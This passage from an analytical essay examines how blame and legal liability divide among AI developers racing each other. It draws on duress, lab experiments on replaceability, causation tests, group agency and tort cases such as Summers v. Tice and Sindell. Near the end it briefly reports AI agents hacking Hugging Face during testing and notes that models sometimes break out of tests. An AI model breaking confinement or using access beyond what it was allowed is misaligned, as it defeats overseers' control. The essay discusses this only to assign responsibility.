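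If the founders had better options than staying out altogether, entering should be compared with those instead. They might have used the same talent and money for safety research that didn't need a frontier model, or for campaigning for regulation. If that would have reduced the danger to 8 per cent, entering was the worse choice, even though it was better than doing nothing.

Another difficulty would remain even if all the estimates were right. Suppose that 6 of the 9 percentage points of risk come from rivals' systems and 3 from the company's own. The company has reduced the total, but it now runs a 3 per cent risk of killing everyone itself, where before it ran none. Williams's point about George applies here. A utilitarian would care only about the fall from 10 to 9. Someone who thinks we bear special responsibility for what we do ourselves would want a stronger reason before taking on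 those 3 points, particularly since the people at risk have not agreed to it. I would give this some weight, but I think a large enough reduction in the total could outweigh it.

### Why duress fits a company badly

Executives who say competition leaves them no choice are claiming something closer to duress. English criminal law accepts duress as an excuse for most crimes if someone acted under a threat of death or serious injury that a person of reasonable firmness would not have resisted. Duress does not excuse murder, and a threat of financial ruin is not enough. Courts generally deny the defence to people who joined a criminal gang and ought to have foreseen that its members might coerce them.

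Losing market share is much less serious than being threatened with violence, which can sometimes excuse a person for doing harm. An AI company's investors may lose money and its staff may have to find other jobs, but nobody threatens to hurt them. The founders of these companies also chose to compete, several of them after warning publicly about AI races. Many of them say AI could kill a very large number of people, and a threat has to be terrible before it excuses someone for helping to create such a danger. We would not excuse a chemical company that poisoned a town's water to avoid bankruptcy.

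Contract law recognises *economic duress*, but only when one side puts illegitimate pressure on the other, such as by threatening to break an existing contract when the breach would be ruinous. Judges distinguish this from the ordinary rough pressure of business, which AI companies mostly face.

Others in the race have a better claim. A government that fears military defeat fears for its citizens' lives, although it still needs good evidence that the threat is real. An employee in George's position could plead that their family depended on the salary. This wouldn't usually amount to duress, but it could reduce their blame. The plea would be less persuasive from a leading AI researcher, who could easily find well-paid work elsewhere.

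### What people do when they can be replaced

Being replaceable seems to influence what people do, whether or not it is a good excuse. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, beginning with an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. In a second version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, knowing that the mouse would die if they reached a deal. Seventy-two per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

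Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that people in the first version decided once, while the bargainers played ten rounds. Falk and Szech had based their result on the lowest price a seller would accept in any round. Bartling and colleagues tried both versions with one round and with ten, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's operation. The table shows how many participants would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

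| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made hardly any difference, but repetition made a large one. Many people who refused in some rounds gave in during others. In any case, bargaining between two people is a poor test of the replacement argument, because either of them could save the mouse by refusing.

Falk and colleagues tested this excuse more directly. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, but if anyone took it, all eight mice would die. At least one person in every group took the money, so all the mice died. Across the groups, 58.6 per cent of people took it, compared with 46.0 per cent of the 124 people who each decided alone about a single mouse.

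A group member could save the mice only if the other seven all refused. Given how often people refused, the chance of that was about 0.2 per cent, yet a quarter of the participants put it above 35 per cent. Those who thought they were more likely to make the difference were much more likely to refuse, so many people behaved better than they would have if they had known how little their choice mattered. Falk and colleagues estimate, however, that about 14 per cent would have refused regardless.

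They also estimate that only about 9 per cent of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. This figure depends on a statistical model, but if it is roughly right, the groups had a collective action problem. Most members would have given up €10 to save the mice, and many took the money because they expected somebody else to.

People who want the money have a motive to tell themselves that their choice won't matter. To check for this self-deception, Falk and colleagues asked uninvolved observers to predict the results of a second experiment, which used a donation to a charity for children with cancer. The observers' predictions were similar to the participants', so self-deception probably isn't the main explanation. Some participants in this experiment decided one after another, and almost nobody refused the money after learning that someone before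 them had taken it.

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found an even larger effect in a market of five buyers and five sellers, where each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only once, 16 per cent attempted trades for a tiny profit. When each could trade up to three times, 32 per cent did. When anyone could make all the trades, so that others could always step in for a person who refused, 83 per cent did. The researchers also told some traders about an earlier session with many active traders, and told others about one with few. Those who expected more activity traded more themselves. Because the researchers chose who got which information, this is good evidence that expecting others to trade affects behaviour.

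The traders considered trading about equally inappropriate under all three sets of rules, but under the last they did it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) are more hopeful about norms. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, they say their experiments are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits how much people act on the excuse. The 2017 working paper of the same title made the stronger claim that people don't use the excuse when a norm marks the selfish act as immoral, but do when no such norm exists.

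These results are hard to reconcile if a norm works just by existing. Its effect may depend on how strongly people hold it, or on whether others will see them break it. Participants in these experiments were mostly anonymous and risked small amounts of money. AI executives act in public, which should make norms more powerful, but they also have far more to gain by ignoring them. Norms about AI are also less settled than norms about laboratory mice or vaccines. Many people think it is wrong to release an unsafe model, but they disagree about what counts as unsafe.

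### Can talk of a race start one?

If people behave worse when they expect others to, telling them that they are replaceable might change what they do. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, tested this on 2,414 people in Germany. Participants chose between products such as a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train journey with much lower emissions. Choosing the flight could earn them money, while choosing the train could trigger a donation to cut emissions. Some participants also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat if they didn't. These participants chose the more polluting option more often, especially for travel and clothing, and expected more of the other participants to do so too. These preliminary results suggest that the excuse that someone else would do it anyway can make the behaviour more common.

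Merton named this kind of effect the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. Whether talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling depends on which game the developers are in. In the assurance game described earlier, a company is careful as long as it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If alarming talk lowers both companies' estimates from 60 to 40 per cent, they will rush when they would otherwise have been careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would rush with or without such talk.

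In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for countries to cooperate. Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this argument to the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Like Rendall and colleagues, he saw little evidence that China's government was racing to superintelligence, and feared that American talk of a race would start one.

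The Cold War is a precedent for a race driven partly by mistaken fear of a rival. In the 1960 presidential campaign John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken it in land-based missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of this period, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But the Soviet Union also had other reasons to build missiles, including its humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

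*Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Ó hÉigeartaigh and argues that mythmaking keeps AI looking inevitable, particularly in war. It points out that some people who promote this story also benefit from it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, leads a think tank that aims to bring Silicon Valley's technology to the American military, and one of his ventures has tested AI-guided drones in Ukraine. Such interests are a good reason to examine these people's claims closely, but they don't show that the claims about the advantage AI gives an army are wrong. The paper also mostly interprets the story rather than measuring how much it changes what governments do.

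People who think the US–China race is real can point to evidence of intense rivalry over AI. China announced in 2017 that it meant to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek says it aims to build AGI, and its models compete directly with American ones. These facts are weaker evidence of a government plan to reach superintelligence first, which is what Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted.

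A false belief in a race can also become true. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If America launches such a programme and China responds, telling either side that there is no race will no longer help. Each will need evidence that the other is slowing down.

Anyone who tells the public that the race can't be stopped may therefore share some responsibility for its speed. Barnett and colleagues use their prediction to recruit engineers, and if it persuades enough of them to join, full automation will come sooner. It's still acceptable to publish a forecast one believes, but the forecaster can't claim to be only an observer.

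### One employee's answer

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, responded to the race by quitting. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left Anthropic before his stock options vested, when he had not yet earned the right to keep them. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

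Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's absence may have slowed its work very little. But his replacement would probably not have written those posts, which drew more than 100 million views. Giving up the options also made his warning harder to dismiss as self-interested. Anthropic decided two months later to delay its next model, but it is impossible to say whether his warning influenced that decision, and Amodei gave other reasons. By leaving, Coxon also gave up whatever influence he had inside the company. Employees who stay can still refuse particular work or threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

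## How is responsibility divided when many people's acts produce one harm?

Anthropic could hire someone to take over Coxon's work. Sometimes nobody needs to step in, because other people have already done enough to cause the harm. Suppose five companies each release an AI model that can break into the software hospitals use to run their equipment, and all five know this from their own tests. Criminals use the five models together to attack a country's hospitals. The hospitals close for a week, and some patients die. Any one of the models would have been enough for the same attack.

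The criminals are to blame, but most people would blame the companies too. It is hard to say why, since removing any single release would have changed nothing. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several acts were each enough to bring about the result.

### Who caused the attack?

Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, which says that an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If company A had not released its model, the criminals would have used the other four and the hospitals would have closed anyway. So by this test, A did not cause the attack. The same is true of B, C, D and E, so none of the releases caused the attack, even though they made it possible. The excuse that someone else would have done it relies on the same reasoning.

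Courts have met this problem in cases about fires. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, say that concluding neither fire caused the damage goes against common sense and court decisions. They can find hardly anyone who accepts that conclusion. One who does is the German lawyer Friedrich Toepel, who suspects that a closer look at such cases would always show one cause acting slightly before the other. Wright and Puppe answer that fires which join before they reach the house reinforce each other.

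Two attempts to repair the test end up counting irrelevant things as causes. The first is to describe the harm in more detail. An attack *with five models* would not have happened without A's release. But by the same method, a hat contributed to an injury if we describe the injury as one to someone in a hat. The second is to remove all five releases at once, which does prevent the attack, and count each of them as a cause. But if we add a bakery to the list, removing all six also prevents the attack. Removing the bakery alone changes nothing, but the same is true of each release, so the bakery would count as a cause too.

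The American lawyer Richard Wright developed a better test from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It asks whether an act was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS for short. For company A it works like this:

1. List some conditions that really existed and were together enough for the harm. Here they could be A's release, the criminals' decision to attack and the hospitals' vulnerable software. The other four releases stay off the list.
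2. Cross out A's release.
3. Check whether the remaining conditions are still enough. Criminals with no model could not have carried out the attack, so they aren't, and A's release was a cause.

We can make the same kind of list for each of the other companies, so all five count as causes under the NESS test. The bakery doesn't, because removing it from a list never stops the rest from being enough to produce the harm.

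The test is harder to apply if the criminals used only A's model. B's model was available and would have served just as well, but it played no part in the attack, so only A should count as a cause. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, doubts that the NESS test gives this answer as it stands. In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem to be enough for Pamela's death, so Claire seems to have caused it. Wright replies that the conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern objects that the first two conditions were already enough, since Pamela ends up dead whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to kill her. He thinks the test needs an explicit model of how one event leads to another.

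If the criminals used only A's model, then B, C, D and E did the same thing as A, with the same knowledge, and happened not to cause any deaths. They can still be to blame for the risk they took, though not for the deaths.

### Could each company have stayed out of it?

A person who causes a harm isn't always to blame for it, as the example of the driver with the faulty brakes showed. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) propose that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they chose freely, their choice was one of its causes under the NESS test, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

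The last condition requires only that the person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, not that they could have prevented it. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The second would have fired whatever the first did, so the first could not have saved the victim. Braham and van Hees still hold the first sniper responsible, because he could have avoided being one of the killers. Similarly, Company A could not have kept the hospitals open, but it could have avoided taking part in closing them.

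To be responsible, a person must also have had an alternative that we could reasonably expect them to take. A driver who hands over his car at gunpoint isn't responsible if the thief then uses it to rob a bank. We can't expect a herder to remove all his animals from an overgrazed pasture if his family would starve, but he could probably have kept fewer. Each of the five companies could have trained its model to refuse requests for such attacks, or offered the full version only to people who defend hospital computers, so each is responsible.

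Braham and van Hees assume for simplicity that everyone knows what each combination of choices would lead to, which is seldom true of AI. They also deliberately leave open how much responsibility each person bears. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) calls their theory the most influential formal account of its kind, but disagrees with their definition of causation.

### Does blame shrink as more people join in?

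One way to put a number on it comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. They define the *degree of responsibility* of an act for an outcome as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote on the winning side is already decisive and has a degree of 1. An act that was not a cause at all has a degree of 0.

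In the hospital attack, company A's release would have been decisive only if the other four companies had held back. So *k* is 4 and each company's degree of responsibility is 1/5. With two companies it would be 1/2, and with one it would be 1. The criminals' decision to attack also has a degree of 1, because the hospitals would have stayed open without it.

These numbers are not shares of a fixed total. The degrees add up to 6 for the six winning voters in the close election and to almost 2 for the eleven in the landslide. We therefore can't use the formula to divide a bill for damages.

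Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the formula roughly matches how people assign responsibility. But Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and considers several others. In one, the degree of responsibility halves with each change needed. Two companies would still each have a degree of 1/2, but five would each have only 1/16. We can't tell from the case itself which version is right.

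The degree doesn't measure blame. If it did, company A could reduce its blame from 1/5 to 1/6 by persuading a sixth company to release a similar model. When five people each knowingly give the same victim a fatal dose of poison, each is fully to blame for the murder. Each company pays less in damages when more companies share the bill, but blaming A fully doesn't reduce the blame that B deserves.

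Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out people's intentions and what else they could have done. It measures how far an outcome was from depending on one act. Engineers can use this to check how well a system would survive a breakdown. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for keeping an aircraft in the air, the aircraft can lose any one of them and stay up. The hospital attack would likewise have gone ahead if any four of the companies had held back, so preventing it required something that bound all five. A low degree of responsibility is therefore a good reason to want a common rule, but not to go easy on the companies.

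Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the possibilities he saw beforehand, weighted by how likely he thought each one was. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as any other to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

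Suppose company A was certain that criminals would attack with whatever was available, but thought there was an even chance that no other company would release a similar model. Its degree of blame is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/5, or 0.6, three times its degree of responsibility. But if it thought an attack was only 1 per cent likely, its degree of blame would fall to 0.006. Companies could therefore escape blame by persuading themselves that their models were safe. To avoid this, a court can use the beliefs that the company ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern's example is a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing about side effects that other doctors have described in print. The five companies had their own test results, so they would need a very good reason for thinking an attack unlikely.

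### Contributions too small to notice

Each release in the hospital case was more than enough to cause the harm. But many harms, like the theft by Glover's bandits, are made up of contributions too small for anyone to notice.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a dial a thousand times, and the victim ends up in terrible pain, though he can't feel the difference any single turn makes. The torturers then change their method. Each now presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, compares this to walking across a lawn. One person's walk leaves no visible trace, but the lawn would be ruined if everyone did it.

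Parfit thought the second group of torturers were acting just as badly as the first. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Philosophers disagree about whether each torturer's act harms nobody. Vance (2025) thinks that, as Parfit describes the case, no single turn of the dial causes any harm, but finds this conclusion odd.

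Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends judging acts by their consequences, and tries to show that we can condemn the torturers on that basis without appealing to sets of acts. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. One customer in 25 triggers an order, and the rest make no difference to how many chickens die. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore causes one chicken's death on average. Kagan believes there is a trigger in every case of this kind. If we asked one of Parfit's victims how they felt after each turn of the dial, they would say they felt fine at first and describe agony by the end, so some turn must have changed the answer.

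The philosopher Julia Nefsky, who calls the puzzle the "Problem of Collective Harm", disputed this in a reply published the same year. She argued that the boundary between one level of pain and the next can be vague, just as there is no exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. If so, there need not be a single turn that moves the victim from one level to the next. Other critics point out that people often know something about where the triggers are. A customer with good reason to think that the week's sales will end well short of triggering the next order can expect to do much less harm than the average per purchase.

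Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that any solution to the problem of collective harm must first explain how one person's act can help to bring about or prevent the result. Other moral reasons, such as a reason not to take part in something wrong, can add to that explanation but can't replace it. She doesn't conclude that small contributions are innocent. In earlier work, she argued that an act can help without making a difference by itself, provided that the result isn't already settled.

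The AI industry probably includes both kinds of case. Suppose rival companies cut a month from their testing after every tenth early release in the industry. A company that doesn't know the count has a one in ten chance of triggering the cut, so its early release shortens their testing by about three days on average. Kagan's method works well here, but it would be hard to apply to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a ministry hands its decisions to AI one at a time, its officials will at some stage no longer be in charge, but there may be no single handover that ends their control. In that case, we need something like Parfit's or Nefsky's account to explain why the officials shouldn't ignore each small step.

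### When nobody did anything wrong

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of finding anyone responsible for a result when many people each contributed a little to it. He was writing about government, where a policy can pass through so many officials that each can plausibly blame another.

Sometimes the only difficulty is that outsiders can't find out who did what. Investigators with access to emails and test records can often solve that. It's more troubling if they find out everything and there is still nobody to blame. We can turn the hospital attack into such a case by supposing that none of the five models was dangerous alone and that the criminals needed all five, each for a different stage. Every company had tested its model carefully, and nobody could have predicted what the combination would do. The table compares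 this version with the original case.

| | Any one model was enough | All five were needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes on the "but for" test** | None of the five | All five |
| **Causes on the NESS test** | All five | All five |
| **Degree of responsibility** | 1/5 each | 1 each |
| **Could they have known?** | Yes | No |
| **To blame** | All five | None of the five |

The degree of responsibility is five times as high in the case where the companies are blameless, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of blame.

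In a 2012 article that uses climate change as its example, Ibo van de Poel and co-authors defined the problem of many hands as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility. Whether a gap is problematic depends on why we want to assign responsibility. If we want to blame people who deserve it, and nobody does, the gap is not a problem. But if we want to prevent the next attack, it is a serious problem that no company has the job of testing how its model works with the others. Someone needs a forward-looking responsibility to run such tests, even though nobody was to blame for their absence.

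The companies can plead ignorance about the first attack, but after it they know that models that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. If they keep testing their models separately and a similar attack follows, they will have much less of an excuse.

### Can a company be to blame when its directors are not?

When we blame "the company" for a release, we are blaming something that acts only through people. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can still be responsible in its own right. Pettit had earlier described three workers who vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. We can adapt his example to the board of one of the five companies.

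A company's board has three directors, who must decide whether to release a new model. They vote separately on whether the model is useful enough to customers, whether its safeguards are strong enough, and whether the company has tested it for long enough. Under the rules, the company will release the model if each question gets a majority of yes votes.

| | Useful enough? | Safeguards strong enough? | Tested enough? | Favours release? |
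|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Carla** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rules |

The company releases the model, although every director thinks it shouldn't. If patients' families complain, each director can truthfully say they opposed the release. Pettit thought the victims in such a case could blame only the group as a whole.

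List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form a judgement about that choice from the evidence, and can control what it does. A company with a board, records and settled procedures may meet these conditions. Its judgements can also differ from those of every person in it, so blaming the company isn't the same as blaming its directors. A practical argument for holding groups responsible is that people could otherwise design organisations that did harm while leaving nobody to blame.

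Braham and van Hees reply that the directors may be responsible after all, because any of them could have avoided helping to cause the release by voting no on every question. But if it's unacceptable for directors to vote against what they honestly believe, we can't demand this of them, and Pettit is right that none of them is responsible. On a real board, though, a director who saw what the votes would lead to could ask for a direct vote on the release. If Ana, Ben and Carla all understood the result and said nothing, we can blame them as well as the company. They might also be to blame for adopting such a rule if they could have foreseen its effect.

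In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) take a position between the two. They treat institutions as able to bear moral responsibility, but think this ability ultimately comes from their members.

### Can an industry be to blame for not organising?

The five companies have no shared board or procedure for forming a joint judgement, so List and Pettit's argument applies to each company but not to the industry. In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held asked whether we can blame a group that isn't organised. In one of her examples, strangers on an underground train watch one passenger attack another. They could easily stop the attacker together, though perhaps not alone. Held thought such a group can be responsible for failing to act when any reasonable person could see what its members ought to do.

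If it isn't obvious what to do, she thought they can still be responsible for failing to form a group that could decide. Suppose several passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building. They disagree about how to free him, and he bleeds to death while each waits for the others. It would be unfair to blame any of them for not knowing the best method, but they could have stopped and agreed on one.

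The second example fits the AI industry better than the first, because developers disagree about what would make AI safe. They also have fewer excuses than the passers-by. There are only a few frontier developers, their executives know one another, and they have had years rather than minutes to act. Some have belonged to a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators, which shows that rivals can at least announce the same policy.

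On the other hand, the passers-by all want to save the trapped man, whereas the companies are competing for customers and investors. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, and an American company can't do much to make a Chinese one join. Held's argument can therefore only give the companies a duty to try to organise. Suppose company A had proposed that all five test their models for hacking ability before release, B and C had accepted, and D and E had refused. D and E would then be more to blame than the others for the industry's failure to organise. A, B and C would still be to blame for their own releases, which they could have held back whatever D and E did.

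### Sharing a duty without sharing blame

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was often the wrong place to start. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she describes Sandy, a mother of two who has to leave her flat because the owner is converting the building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat within reach of her job, and she faces homelessness. The landlords and agents she deals with obey the law and mostly treat her decently. Young argued that Sandy still suffers an injustice, which results from the combined effect of many people's ordinary choices about housing, work and transport.

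Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to such an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change the conditions that produce it. People can usually meet this responsibility only by acting together. Young thought that talk of blame made people defensive and led them to spend their energy clearing their own names.

Young suggested four things to consider when deciding how much someone should do: how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how easily they could act with others. In the AI race, a supplier of advanced chips has a lot of power, while well-paid researchers and shareholders benefit. Hospitals and their patients have a strong interest in safer models, and professional associations already have members they can organise. Under her model, many people whom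 nobody would blame for the hospital attack therefore have duties, including some of its possible victims.

Her critics object that this lets people off too lightly. In the foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that someone who has a duty to help change an unjust situation and does nothing becomes blameworthy in time. If responsibility only ever looked forward, people who ignored it would never be blamed. Suppose a company has a duty in January to help set up joint testing and decides not to. In December criminals carry out an attack that joint testing would have prevented. The company's duty was forward-looking in January, but by December we can look back and see that it failed to meet it.

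Some wrongdoers would also welcome the idea that everybody is responsible, such as an executive who released a model despite alarming test results and might prefer to discuss society's shared duties. Young would not have allowed this, because she kept the ordinary idea of blame for people whose wrongdoing we can identify and meant her model to add to it. Under her approach, we could blame all five companies for knowingly releasing dangerous models and apply the social connection model to the competition that encouraged them to do it. Nussbaum's objection still applies to that second part and seems right, so we should keep a record of who carries out their forward-looking duties, but we can still assign those duties.

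### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

The companies in these cases released models that did what criminals told them to do, but AI can also act in ways that nobody asked for. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers can't fully predict or control what the machines will do after learning, so it would be unfair to blame the makers for it. We can't sensibly blame the machine either, so there may be no one who is responsible for the harm.

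In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2025) accepts that AI makes responsibility difficult, but argues that this is because too many agents are responsible when AI does harm. He calls this "responsibility abundance", and argues that the hard part is dealing with so many responsible agents in practice.

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to hack Hugging Face in July 2026, but people there decided what abilities to test, how to confine the agents and how closely to watch them. They are responsible for those decisions even if they didn't foresee the exact attack. Similarly, the owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for leaving the gate open. Matthias's argument was stronger when people had little experience of how learning machines go wrong. Developers now know that their models sometimes break out of tests, so they can foresee that kind of behaviour even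 if they can't foresee each instance.

There could still be a responsibility gap if the harm were of a wholly new kind and the developers had looked for dangers as carefully as anyone could expect. This would resemble the version of the hospital attack in which nobody could have predicted what the five models would do together. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap is either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a collective can be responsible, rather than a separate problem. Which of the two it is depends on how we understand an AI system's agency. Thompson, List and Pettit were discussing these problems years before ChatGPT came out.

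Porter and colleagues also see AI as a severe case of many hands, because so many people influence what a system does. They assume that an AI system can't be morally responsible, since it can't choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, since no legal system treats it as a person. They distinguish several ways people and institutions can be responsible. One is *role-responsibility*, the tasks and duties that come with a position. Assigning such duties in advance can prevent some gaps. In the hospital case, for example, one person at each company could have the duty to report dangerous test results to the other four.

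A badly designed duty can give everyone else somebody to blame. Porter and colleagues therefore propose that a duty should be clearly stated, suited to the situation, achievable with the support the person has, and compatible with their other duties. For instance, it isn't fair to make an engineer responsible for delivering a model on time if this conflicts with their duty to make sure it is safe. If the engineer misses a danger while rushing to meet the deadline, the manager who set it shares the blame.

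## Who answers in law for harm that grows out of an industry's competition?

A court has to decide who pays for a harm even when philosophers disagree about who is to blame, because if no defendant pays, the victim bears the whole loss. American judges have held defendants liable when nearly every firm in a trade neglected the same precaution, and when victims couldn't tell which of several careless people had hurt them. But those rulings depend on facts that may be missing when AI causes harm.

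### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted the gale, but neither tug had a working receiver. Although only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers, Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He reasoned that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, so courts must have the final say on what care requires.

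Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand wrote the test as a formula. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than *PL*, the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If $2 million of monitoring would prevent a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million loss, *B* is $2 million and *PL* is $5 million, so a company that doesn't monitor is negligent.

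A company in a race will want to count the customers it would lose to faster rivals as part of *B*, the burden of taking precautions. An economist would mostly leave them out, because its rivals would gain what it lost. A judge who agreed with the economist would give little weight to the argument that competition left no time for testing.

A victim who used Hand's reasoning against an AI developer would have to name a precaution that was available at a sensible price. That was easy with radio receivers, which anyone could buy. Nobody sells a device that makes a model reliably follow instructions, and experts disagree about which safety methods work. The argument is stronger for ordinary measures such as isolating a test from the internet and watching what the models do.

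### Two hunters and two hundred drug companies

Charles Summers was hunting quail with two companions when both fired at a bird in his direction, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but he couldn't prove which one had fired that pellet. Under the usual rule he would have lost against both, since each was only 50 percent likely to have caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused it. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury.

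Suppose criminals break into a hospital's computers with one of two AI models and erase the evidence of which one they used. If both developers were careless in releasing their models, a court could require each to prove that the criminals did not use its model. A developer that runs its model on its own computers might be able to prove this from its logs, so the rule would reward good record-keeping. A developer that let anyone download its model would have no such records. The hospital would still have to show that both developers were careless, and courts might hesitate to apply the rule to ten developers instead of two. A developer whose model the criminals did not use could also have to pay for harm it did not cause.

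The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours that she attributed to it. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could show that it hadn't made those pills. If the damages were $10 million and she sued companies with 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the market, they would owe $5 million, $3 million and $1 million. Under a later Californian ruling, she could not recover the remaining $1 million from them.

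Dividing liability by market share is roughly fair over many cases when companies sold the same drug, because one with a tenth of the sales probably caused about a tenth of the injuries. AI models differ, so a careful developer with half the market may cause much less harm than a careless one with a twentieth, yet it would pay ten times as much. It's also unclear how a court should measure market share, since a model's share of users may differ greatly from its share of computing or revenue. Most American courts have refused to apply *Sindell* to products that vary in how dangerous they are.

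### What the statutes cover

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. This prevents them from using the responsibility gap as a legal defense. When the governor signed the bill, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

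The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. A defendant can't blame the AI model, but it can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that others, such as a customer who misused the model, were partly at fault. The victim must still prove negligence or some other recognised wrong.

Europe has made larger changes. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if no one proves they were careless. It covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May changed it.) Member states had until 9 December to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

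Several of its rules suit harms with many contributors. For example, if the five models in the earlier hospital attack were on sale in Europe after that date, the families of patients who died might sue the models' makers.

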